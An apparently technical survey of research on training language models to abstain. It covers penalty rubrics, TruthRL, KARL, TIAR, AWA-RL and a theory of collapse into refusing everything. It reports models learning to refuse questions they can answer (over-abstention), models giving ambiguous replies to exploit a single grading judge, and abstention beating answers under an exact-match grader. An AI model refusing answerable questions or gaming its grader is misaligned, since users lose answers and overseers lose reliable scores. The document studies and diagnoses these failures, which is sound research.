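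Accuracy minus the score at a penalty of 1 gives the rate of wrong answers. With the check, Gemini's wrong answers fell from about 28 per hundred questions to 9 and its correct answers fell by 10, so about a third of the answers it withdrew were right. For the other three models, the share was between about 19% and 29%. At a penalty of 1, withdrawing an answer improves the expected score if the answer is less than 50% likely to be right, so these withdrawals were justified on average, even though they lowered plain accuracy.

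The improvement at a stated penalty of 0 is only 1 or 2 points per hundred questions, and it comes from choosing between two answers, not from abstaining. The check also needs three calls to the model instead of one, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the extra calls.

Stating the rule helped even without the check. At a penalty of 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. Claude Opus 4.5 declined about a third of the plain questions, and it got 9 more per hundred right when instructed in the rubric to guess. If it then answered every question, it was right on roughly 27% of those it would otherwise have declined. Those abstentions too were justified, on average, at a penalty of 1, but they lowered its accuracy a lot.

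### Below zero at penalties of 3 and 9

At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check. A program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored 0.

A score is negative only if accuracy on the questions answered is below the break-even threshold, so excess caution cannot produce one. At a penalty of 3, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, and at a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were. The rubric had told the models to answer only when their confidence was above those levels. They abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough, which is why Kalai and colleagues call them strongly overconfident. A model could also have declined some questions it should have answered, which the average would not show.

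With no rule stated in the question, about 72% of the answers Gemini 3 Pro gave were right, close to the 75% it would need at a penalty of 3. The other three models were further from that level, with 51% to 55% of their answers right.

A negative score also makes the middle category very attractive to any procedure that adjusts a model to raise its average score. Suppose a model has an average score of S and begins to decline a random share q of the questions. Its new average is

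(1 − q) × S.

If S is −0.8, declining half of the questions at random raises the average to −0.4, and declining all of them raises it to 0. The model doesn't need to know which of its answers are doubtful. (If S is positive, random abstention lowers the score.)

Careful abstention can score much better than the 0 a model gets by refusing every question. With a penalty of 3, Gemini 3 Pro's answers to the plain questions average about −0.13 without the consistency check and about +0.34 with it. But to reach such a score, a model has to tell its reliable answers from its doubtful ones, and refusing everything doesn't require that skill. Training on a penalty meant to discourage errors can therefore produce a model that refuses everything, an outcome that Moon notes in earlier work on reinforcement learning.

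### Do models act on the stated threshold?

A model that answers too often may overestimate its chance of being right, or it may estimate that chance well but ignore the threshold. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found signs of both problems. They asked models to answer or abstain and to state their confidence, and varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100. Abstention rates hardly changed, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models got most of the questions wrong. Telling the models to base their decisions on their stated confidence made almost no difference.

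Wang and colleagues then overrode each model's own decision by applying the break-even threshold to its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more, so their stated confidence contained information about their reliability that their own decisions did not reflect. But all ten still scored below 0, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was too high. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, about 84 percentage points above its actual accuracy.

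Moon gave 12 small model versions the wording of the open rubric. At a threshold of 0.75, all of them scored below zero, like the frontier models. To separate the two possible causes, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some relied partly on their own assessment of the answer instead of the stated probability, but even so, the threshold had very little effect.

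The reply format mattered far more. With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. This rose to 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". A higher threshold should never make a model abstain less, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it. A high abstention rate can thus come from how a prompt offers the middle category rather than from how that category is scored.

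The added line improved the scores. At a threshold of 0.75, the average rose to slightly above 0, but the models reached it by answering only 9% of the questions. A larger open model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 0.33 at the same threshold without the line, so a model can beat constant abstention under this rule without it.

Not all of this applies to the strongest models. The four models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, whereas Moon's small models showed no detectable increase between 0.75 and 0.9 on a similar set of questions. Moon's results still show that evaluators need to vary the threshold and keep the rest of the prompt fixed to find out whether a model follows the rule.

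### Limits of the method

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Someone who asks a chatbot about an elevator's load limit expects it to realise that a mistake could be dangerous. An open rubric removes the need for that judgment, so a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly and still misjudge the stakes in ordinary conversation. Questions without a stated rule could test how well a model judges the stakes, but the examiner would have to decide how harmful each error is.

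Kalai and colleagues also describe the three grades as deliberately simple. A reply that begins "I would guess ..." gives the user an answer and a warning, and neither "correct" nor "abstention" captures both. The grades also treat a slightly wrong number the same as a completely invented one. Exact probabilities are not always a good substitute, as they illustrate with a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

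The experiment changed only the prompts. Kalai and colleagues did not train any of the four models on the stated scores, so the results show how existing models respond to those scores, but not what they would learn from training on them.

Moon used worked examples rather than rewards to train OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold of 0.5 or 0.9. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold it had not seen, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But this version answered 93% when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

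## Training with +1, 0 and −1: TruthRL and KARL

The simplest way to train a model to abstain is to use the three grades as rewards: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this, and its models made far fewer errors and sometimes gave more correct answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the same rewards, but its models stopped answering questions they could have got right. Both teams trained the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, so the rewards alone cannot explain the difference.

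### What TruthRL changed

Wei, Yang and colleagues (not the SimpleQA team) told their models to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if they were uncertain. A language-model judge compared each answer with a reference answer. The test questions came from CRAG, NaturalQuestions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In half of the experiments, the models also received retrieved documents, including up to 50 web pages per question for CRAG.

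The main measure is a "truthfulness score", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. It equals the average three-way training reward, so it has the same break-even threshold of 0.5. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents. The right-or-wrong reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

| Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean reward |
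|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% | 0.053 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 0.208 |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 0.372 |

Training with the three-way reward halved the errors and still raised accuracy by 8 points. The resulting model gave about 24 fewer answers per hundred questions than the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, but only about 4 fewer correct ones. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, answering less often gave it a higher score.

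Without documents, the models had to rely on memory and lost more accuracy. Averaged over the four question sets, Qwen's accuracy fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its errors fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. This is still a large gain under the reward, because the model gave about 4 fewer correct answers and 48 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions.

On MuSiQue, whose questions require a model to combine several facts, the trained models abstained too rarely. Both scored below zero with and without documents, sometimes only slightly, so they would have scored higher by always abstaining. Llama without documents got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so only about a third of the answers it gave were correct.

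### Did the model learn what it does not know?

Wei, Yang and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that it did. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, the trained Llama abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong on the rest. Models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all the questions wrongly. This is evidence against bluffing, but it can't show whether the trained Llama abstains too often, because the set contains hardly any questions it should have answered.

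The training records are more informative. Wei, Yang and colleagues found that abstention rose during training in groups of sampled answers that contained only errors and abstentions, and fell in groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer. Under the right-or-wrong reward, abstention soon disappeared almost completely.

The trained Llama also did well on questions that name the candidate answers, such as which of two things is larger. It improved mostly by answering more of them correctly. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% to 68.9%, while its abstention rate rose only from 10.7% to 14.6%.

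Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently tested TruthRL's reward in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. They retrained three models with it and checked how the original models had done on the questions that the retrained ones declined. On average over three question sets, the original models had got 84% of those questions wrong. The other 16% is far below the 50% needed to make answering worthwhile, so the abstentions were justified on average, though the average may hide some questions that the model knew well.

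The same comparison suggests that a confidence filter can screen out wrong answers about as well as TruthRL's learned abstention. Zhang, Wang and colleagues left the original models unchanged and withheld their least certain answers, using an outside estimate of confidence. The best estimate was semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. When this filter withheld as many answers as TruthRL, 85% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 84% for TruthRL. TruthRL kept an advantage only because training had also improved the answers themselves.

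This suggested training the model only for accuracy and using a separate filter to select which answers to withhold. With a filter that uses the model's internal activations, the error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's at the same coverage, and the method did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Developers can also change the coverage without retraining the model, and the model is never rewarded for abstaining.

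One TruthRL experiment ended in near-total abstention. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with a program that looked for the exact reference text, the trained model got 3.6% of the CRAG questions wrong, essentially none right, and declined the rest. The program marked correct answers as errors because their wording differed from the reference. Abstaining therefore usually scored better than answering, even though it was useless to anyone who wanted an answer.

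### The abstention trap

Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 examples from NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions. Early in training, the three-way reward made abstention rise rapidly while accuracy fell, which they call the "abstention trap". The effect was worst when each update used 64 questions, and in that setting Llama quickly reached 100% abstention and stopped learning.

A single GRPO group shows where the push comes from. Suppose the model samples eight answers to a question it finds hard, and six are wrong and two are abstentions. The average reward is

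(6 × (−1) + 2 × 0) / 8 = −0.75.

Each abstention scores 0.75 above this average and each error 0.25 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards (about 0.43) gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. The update makes abstention more likely and errors less likely, as it should on a question the model cannot answer.

Such groups are common enough to be a problem. Gao and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from both models on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with other answers, those with only errors and abstentions were the most common. Groups that could have trained the model to abstain less were rarer. If a model knows a subject well and always tries to answer, its samples contain no abstentions, so the update has none to discourage.

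The push toward abstaining then spreads through the shared weights to questions the model can answer. Bottman and Oblomkov measured this spillover in a model that judged logic problems. Before reinforcement learning, an update on one class of problem changed the model's verdicts on another class about as much as its verdicts on the class being updated. Once abstentions appear among the samples for easy questions, training on those questions begins to counter the push, but by then the model may be abstaining too often to produce the correct answers that training needs to reinforce.

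Lowering the reward for abstention does not remove the incentive to abstain. Gao and colleagues point out that in a group containing only errors and abstentions, abstention has a positive advantage whenever its reward is higher than an error's. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. If an abstention in the example received −0.5 instead of 0, the advantages would still be exactly +1.73 and −0.58. This may help explain why Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that retraining TruthRL with other abstention rewards barely changed its coverage.

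It is less clear why TruthRL avoided the trap. Its training also used 64 questions per update and the same weak KL anchor (β = 0.001). But its models reasoned before answering, while Gao and colleagues' models gave short answers without reasoning, and the training questions differed too. Neither team tested which of these differences mattered. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the trap from a general theory of such training and tries to reconcile TruthRL's success with that theory.

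### How much reward the cautious models left unclaimed

A model that abstains a lot might be exploiting the reward, or it might have failed to learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. The mean reward helps to distinguish the two. If the model earns more by abstaining than it would by answering, the reward scheme favours caution. If a model that answers more often earns more under the same scheme, the cautious model could have earned more than it did.

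The table shows the results on NaturalQuestions. The last column, calculated from the published percentages, gives each model's score under +1, 0 and −1 grading, regardless of the reward used to train it.

| Model and training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −0.166 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 0.126 |
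| Llama-3.1-8B, three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.234 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% | −0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, right-or-wrong reward | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | −0.260 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 0.068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 0.021 |

The cautious Llama model earned more reward than the one that always guessed, which means much of its caution was useful. But it earned less than the KARL version, which answered 13 more questions per hundred and got about 8 more right and 5 more wrong. About 60% of the additional answers were right, which is above the break-even rate of 50%. The cautious model had therefore learned a worse policy than the same rewards allowed, rather than a clever way to collect them.

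The loss on NaturalQuestions is small, at 0.026 points per question, but larger on subjects the model had not trained on. On biomedical questions from BioASQ, the cautious Llama averaged 0.350 points per question and KARL averaged 0.482. KARL answered 24 more questions per hundred and got 77% of the additional ones right. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, three-way training lowered Llama's mean reward from 0.637 to 0.619 because the model carried over a habit of saying "I don't know" that it had learned on a different kind of question.

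Qwen's 83% abstention rate looks much more extreme, but on NaturalQuestions it earned a higher reward than answering more often. KARL made Qwen answer about 34 more questions per hundred, but only 43% of the additional answers were right, so its mean reward fell from 0.068 to 0.021. A user might well prefer the KARL version because it gives twice as many correct answers, but that preference implies an error penalty below 1. On BioASQ, by contrast, the cautious Qwen earned 0.182, less than the 0.214 for a version that always guessed.

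The clearest failure is the run that ended up abstaining on every question. It scored 0, while the same model trained on larger batches scored 0.234. A loophole in the reward scheme can't explain this, because constant abstention scored far below the best available behaviour.

Training on worked examples can also make a model too cautious. Gao and colleagues tested R-Tuning, in which the example answer is "I don't know" for questions the model cannot answer. Llama's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 82% before this training, and afterwards it declined 88% of the questions.

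Gao and colleagues themselves rank the methods by a reliability score, not by mean reward. With T for the share of correct answers, F for wrong answers and U for abstentions, the score is

(1 − U)(1 − F) + U × T,

and KARL leads on it in seven of the eight comparisons. (The exception is Qwen on ARC-Challenge, where the three-way reward scores 91.1 and KARL 89.4.) But the score favours answering more than it first appears to. Since T, U and F add up to 1, it can be rewritten as 2T + F − (T + F)², where T + F is the coverage. One more attempt then raises the score if its chance of being right exceeds twice the coverage minus 1. When coverage is below 50%, even an answer that is certain to be wrong raises the score. The cautious Qwen had a coverage of 17%, so some of the distance between its reliability score of 26 and KARL's 51 reflects answers that cost more than they earned.

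### KARL's reward and its two stages

Gao and colleagues propose KARL as a remedy for the trap. If any of the model's eight sampled answers to a question is correct, KARL treats the question as one the model can answer. A correct answer then scores +1, while errors and abstentions both score −1. If none is correct, an abstention scores +1 and an error −1.

Wei, Yang and colleagues had tried a similar idea. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and marked the question as unknown if none was right. A version of TruthRL that used these labels to reward abstention did slightly worse than the plain three-way reward, with an average score of 23.2 against 25.6. KARL repeats this kind of check at every step, so its labels can change as the model improves.

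Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward of +1 or 0, and the other half use KARL's reward. On the right-or-wrong half, a group containing only errors and abstentions produces no update, which weakens the early push towards abstention. The KARL half keeps the model from losing the habit of abstaining. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward, and the model learns to replace its remaining errors with abstentions.

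Gao and colleagues tested the parts separately with Llama on NaturalQuestions. The last column again shows the mean reward, using scores of +1, 0 and −1.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 0.234 |
| KARL's reward from start to finish | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% | 0.220 |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% | 0.192 |
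| Both stages | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 0.260 |

KARL's reward alone did no better than the three-way reward. The gain came from postponing most of the pressure to abstain until the model had become better at answering. When the first stage postponed all of it by using only right-or-wrong rewards, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage could not restore abstention because none of the sampled replies abstained, and the run ended with 55.5% correct, 44.5% wrong and no abstentions. Training on questions that Llama already answered correctly about 90% of the time led to nearly the same result, with an abstention rate of 0.5%.

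KARL also changes the point at which answering pays. Gao and colleagues do not give a break-even threshold for their reward, but it is possible to calculate one under simple assumptions. Suppose that seven of the eight samples are answers, each with an independent chance p of being right, and consider what the eighth should do. An answer earns +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so it is worth 2p − 1 on average. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven other answers are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷, so it is worth 2(1 − p)⁷ − 1. The two are equal when

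p = (1 − p)⁷,

which gives p ≈ 0.20, against 0.5 for the three-way reward. KARL's raw reward is thus as lenient as an exam with an error penalty of about a quarter of a point. The threshold depends on how many of the other samples are answers: it rises to about 0.28 if only four of them are, and to 0.5 if only one is.

Some of KARL's higher coverage therefore probably comes from a lower standard for answering, not from better detection of questions the model would get wrong. Qwen's results fit this explanation. Its additional answers were right 43% of the time, which is worthwhile at a threshold of 0.2 but not at 0.5. Llama's were right 60% of the time, which is worthwhile at either threshold, so the lower standard cannot explain the whole gain.

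Group size matters for the same reason. With four samples per question, the calculated threshold is about 0.32, and Llama's abstention rate was higher, at 57% instead of 41%. With sixteen samples, the threshold should fall to about 0.13, but the abstention rate stayed at 42%, so the simple calculation does not fully predict the abstention rate.

Gao and colleagues also found that training encouraged ambiguous answers when a single language-model judge assigned all three grades. Such an answer could count as correct if it happened to contain the right answer and as uncertain if it did not, so it avoided the penalty for errors. They therefore used fixed phrases such as "I don't know" to detect abstentions and had the judge grade only the remaining replies. This prevents that exploit but leaves some borderline cases. When asked what type of database Library Literature and Information Science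 is, the model trained with three-way rewards described its contents and added that it did not know the "specific database type", which made the whole reply count as an abstention.

### Changing the abstention reward for each question

TIAR keeps the three-way reward but strengthens or weakens the advantage of an abstention according to the difficulty of the question. It estimates difficulty from the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group, written p̂, and adds

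k × (1 − 2p̂)

to the advantage of each abstention. The constant k sets the strength and is 1 in the main experiments. (*TIAR* calls it λ, but it has nothing to do with the error penalty.) The addition is +1 if every attempt failed, 0 if half succeeded and −1 if all did.

This formula leaves the break-even threshold unchanged. When a group has more errors than correct answers, an abstention already has a positive advantage, and the added term is also positive because p̂ is below 0.5. When correct answers outnumber errors, both are negative. TIAR therefore amplifies the existing effect of the three-way reward. In the worked group of six errors and two abstentions, it raises the advantage of an abstention from +1.73 to +2.73, which should strengthen the early push that Gao and colleagues blame for the trap. If all eight samples are abstentions, TIAR adds nothing because there are no attempts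 from which to estimate p̂.

TIAR makes its adjustment after the usual GRPO calculation because an earlier version, which used 1 − 2p̂ directly as the abstention reward, weakened the signal from rare correct answers. In a group with one correct answer, two abstentions and five errors, the correct answer has an advantage of 2.12 under the three-way reward. Using 1 − 2p̂ directly lowers that to 1.54 and raises the advantage of an abstention from 0.71 to 1.15. In the experiment, the earlier version lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points and improved the abstention score by only 0.15.

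The final version did little better. It was tested on AbstentionBench, which includes unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises or missing information. Llama trained with TIAR had a better abstention score than Llama trained with TruthRL on 17 of 31 sets of questions, and better accuracy on 11 of 24. Setting the strength of the adjustment to 0.3 gave worse results than either 0 or 1, which is hard to explain if the adjustment works as intended. Each result comes from a single training run, so chance could explain differences of this size.

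AWA-RL does move the threshold. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, developed it for search agents, models that look up documents over several steps before they reply. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The starting reward for an abstention is

1 − p^γ,

where p is the model's success rate on that question, estimated before this training by a version that never abstains. The "courage" factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An answer is worth p on average, so answering pays when p + p^γ is greater than 1. With γ = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with γ = 0.2 it is about 0.25. The estimate of p stays fixed during training, so a model that gets better at a question has more and more reason to answer it.

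A second term corrects behaviour across the whole batch. It lowers the reward for abstention if the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it if the model abstains less often. When every reply in a batch is an abstention, each one earns −1, which is less than a wrong answer earns. This discourages abstention when the model is close to refusing everything. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also dropped the KL anchor and used a separate control to keep the model's choices varied, so that the samples should still include some answers.

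The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over three sets of questions that require several search steps. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model. The thresholds are calculated from the formula without the batch correction.

| Courage factor γ | Break-even threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no starting reward for abstention) | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
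| 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

Coverage at the different thresholds is in the expected order. At γ = 0.2, the model made about 16 fewer errors and gave only 2 fewer correct answers per hundred questions.

Whether AWA-RL is better than a fixed reward for abstention depends on if the model has had the preparatory lessons. Zhang, Fan and colleagues favour γ = 0.2 because it scores highest on RA-F1, which is SimpleQA's F-score under another name and tolerates a lot of guessing. At an error penalty of 1, the best AWA-RL setting scores 0.299 and the best fixed reward 0.297. The difference is much larger for a model without the preparatory lessons. With a fixed abstention reward of only 0.05, that model declined 99.9% of the questions, although it answered 49% correctly after the same training without the reward.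 With AWA-RL at γ = 0.2, it answered 46% correctly and abstained on 25%. Zhang, Fan and colleagues did not test the reward for each question and the batch correction separately, so it is unclear which of the two kept the model from declining almost every question.

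## Larger error penalties and the collapse into refusing everything

KARL's team ran into the abstention trap at an error penalty of only 1. A developer who wants fewer errors might raise the penalty to 4 or 5, so that answering is worthwhile only when the model is very likely to be right. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), Che, Yuan and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training on such a penalty makes the model drift towards refusing every question, including those it would almost always get right. They also show that GRPO can replace the penalty the developer chose with a penalty of 1.

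### Why the KL anchor fails to hold

Che and colleagues describe the decision to answer with one number, v, which the model computes for each question and which training adjusts. The chance of answering, P, is the logistic function of v:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−v)).

At v = 2 the model answers 88% of the time, at v = 0 half the time, and at v = −9 about one time in 8,000.

If an answer has probability q of being right, it earns m = q − λ(1 − q) points on average, so the model's average score on that question is P × m. Training changes v in proportion to the slope of this score with respect to v. The slope of P is P(1 − P), so the change is proportional to P(1 − P) × m, and v rises when m is positive and falls when m is negative.

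The KL anchor should stop v from moving too far from its starting value, v₀. But the slope of the KL term contains the same factor, and the total push on v is

P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)],

where β is the strength of the anchor. As P approaches 0, so does P(1 − P), and both forces fade together. Earlier researchers had shown that the reward's push fades when a model becomes nearly certain of its choice. Che and colleagues add that the anchor loses its grip at the same time, just when the model has moved furthest from where it started.

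The table applies the formula to a question that the model gets right 95% of the time, with λ = 4.5, β = 0.01 and an 88% starting chance of answering. Both forces push the model towards answering.

| Chance of answering | P(1 − P) | Reward's push | Anchor's pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.105 | 0.076 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.00065 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 0.00001 |

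The KL penalty that anchors the model to its starting behaviour is also too small to prevent total refusal. For a model that starts by answering 88% of the time, refusing everything has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, so at β = 0.01 the penalty is only 0.02 points per question. In a simulated model with accuracy figures from a public benchmark, Che and colleagues found that refusing everything beat the starting behaviour for any β below 0.116. Developers typically use values between 0.001 and 0.05. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would keep the model answering some questions, because that version grows without limit as the share of questions answered approaches zero, but standard training doesn't use it.

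### Three conditions for a collapse

The collapse needs three conditions, and in the models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of them prevents it.

First, answering everything has to lose points on average, which happens when average accuracy is below the break-even threshold. Suppose λ = 4.5, so the threshold is about 0.82, and a model has a 25% chance of being right on each of 80 questions and a 95% chance on each of another 20. Its average accuracy is 39%, so answering everything scores 0.39 − 4.5 × 0.61, or about −2.36 points per question. Refusing everything scores 0, and answering only the 20 easy questions scores +0.145 points per question, averaged over all 100.

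Second, the questions have to share what Che and colleagues call a bounded readout. The model condenses its knowledge about a question into a signal between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a learned gain, and adds a learned constant shared by all questions. The 80 hard questions push this constant down, which also lowers v for the 20 easy ones. A large enough gain would separate the two groups, but the gain grows only with the logarithm of training time. If each question had its own v, the easy ones would settle at v₀ + m/β, which is about 75 in this example, and the model would answer them almost every time.

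Third, the model must be able to abstain instead of answering. Che and colleagues propose a fix that requires the model to answer every question and report its confidence, so training cannot make it answer less often.

Che and colleagues tested these conditions in simulations where half of the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance. At λ = 1, the average accuracy of 55% was above the 50% threshold, and no model collapsed into refusing everything. At λ = 4.5, a model that could distinguish the two kinds of question well should have answered 46.9% of the questions, but after training it answered none. When they removed the bounds on the signal, the model escaped this collapse and reached the best possible score.

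### Why the reward curve looks healthy

If the model in the 80-and-20 example has the same probability P of answering each question, its average reward is −2.36 × P. As P falls from 88% to 10% and then to 1%, the reward rises from −2.07 to −0.24 and then to −0.02. A developer who plots only the reward sees a curve that climbs steeply and levels off, much as in successful training, while a plot of coverage would immediately show that the model has almost stopped answering. Refusing everything achieves 94% of the possible improvement over answering everything, because the best policy scores only 0.145 points more than refusing everything.

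Che and colleagues prove that, once the collapse is under way, the average reward approaches zero roughly in inverse proportion to training time. The model eventually recovers because it still answers very occasionally, and those rare answers slowly increase the gain until the easy questions separate from the hard ones. In one simulation, the average reward turned positive after about 11,500 units of training time. Lowering β from 0.001 to 0.0001 changed that time by only 3%, so the anchor had little effect. A deployed version that always chose the more likely of its two options would have refused everything for longer, until between 30,000 and 50,000 units.

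### How GRPO can erase the penalty

So far, the calculation has left out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which distorts the penalty most when answers have become rare.

Suppose that one of G sampled replies is an answer with reward r and that the rest are abstentions with reward 0. The group's mean is r/G and its standard deviation is |r|√(G − 1)/G. The advantage of the answer is therefore

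(r − r/G) / (|r|√(G − 1)/G) = ±√(G − 1),

with a plus sign if the answer is right and a minus sign if it is wrong. The size of r has cancelled out. With eight samples, a right answer gets +2.65 and a wrong one −2.65, whether λ is 1, 4.5 or 100.

The answer's average advantage is (2q − 1)√(G − 1), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. At λ = 4.5, this lowers the effective threshold from 0.82 to 0.5. An answer with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.65 points on average under the developer's rule, but with eight samples its average advantage is +1.06, so training encourages the kind of doubtful answer the penalty was meant to stop.

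The threshold moves this far only when the model gives fewer than about one answer per group. When answers are more common, the threshold stays where it should be, but normalisation still weakens the effect of a large penalty. Che and colleagues calculated the push against answering for q = 0.3, with groups of 256 and a 5% chance of answering. Raising λ from 1 to 50 made the push 87 times as strong without normalisation but only about twice as strong with it.

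For a question with a success rate between 0.5 and 0.82, training therefore discourages answers while they are common and encourages them once they are rare. A model that could treat each question separately would end up answering such questions about 1/G of the time, where G is the number of samples per group. Its answer rate would then depend on a setting that developers choose for other reasons.

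Some developers discard groups in which every reply earns the same reward and replace them by sampling new questions, a technique from a method called DAPO. Each update becomes stronger but uses proportionally more samples. Che and colleagues show that the reward's effect per sample stays exactly the same, so the technique can't fix the collapse.

He, He and colleagues (2026) derived the cancellation independently, and for more kinds of group, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. In any group with only two different rewards, the higher one has an advantage of √((1 − ρ)/ρ) and the lower one −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the share of replies that earned the higher reward. Neither advantage depends on the penalty. The penalty's size can affect the advantages only in groups that contain all three grades, which were rare in their training and became rarer over time.

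He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to follow a threshold stated in the prompt. With normalisation, the abstention rates for thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were nearly identical throughout training. They then removed the normalisation and gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds to keep the largest penalties from destabilising training. After these changes, abstention rose with the threshold, from about 19% at 0.1 to 49% at 0.9, and accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

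The cancellation also fits what Zhang, Wang and colleagues found when they varied TruthRL's abstention reward. When the reward was −1, the same as for an error, the models answered nearly everything. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little between there and 0, even though the break-even threshold rises from 5% to 50% over that range.

The same can happen with other rewards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, describes a prediction bonus that was meant to have only a minor influence. When every attempt in a group failed, normalisation cancelled the coefficient that kept the bonus small.

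### Silencing questions the model can answer

Che and colleagues tested the two parts of their theory separately. To test the part about the erased penalty, they left the language model unchanged and trained only the four numbers that controlled whether it answered. The push on those numbers under GRPO's normalisation was the same at every penalty they compared once answers were rare.

To study the collapse, they trained all 1.5 billion parameters of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model, and left out the normalisation to rule it out as the cause. The error penalty was 4.5. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of short factual questions. The model's success rate was 15–35% on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% on the other 20%. Each reply had to begin with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, and a refusal ended the reply. The researchers could therefore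 read the exact chance of answering from the model instead of estimating it from samples.

The researchers tracked 500 high-accuracy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median chance of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs, each with a different random seed. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.00002.

The model could still answer the questions correctly. When the researchers forced it to answer each question 256 times, it was right 94–97% of the time on average throughout training. In each run, at least 432 of the 500 questions had success rates above the break-even threshold at every check, even after allowing a statistical margin for chance. An answer with a 95% success rate earns 0.725 points on average at this penalty, so refusing these questions was clearly over-abstention.

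As a control, Che and colleagues repeated each run with the same random numbers and removed the reward signal from the low-accuracy questions but kept their KL term. The median chance of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement in all three runs. Training on the hard questions had therefore caused the model to stop answering the easy ones.

The researchers also measured the two forces directly on a fixed set of questions at the end of the collapsed runs. The reward's gradient, its total push on the model's weights, had a magnitude of 0, compared with 108 in the control. The anchor's gradient was below 0.0000000002. These results match the prediction that both forces vanish together.

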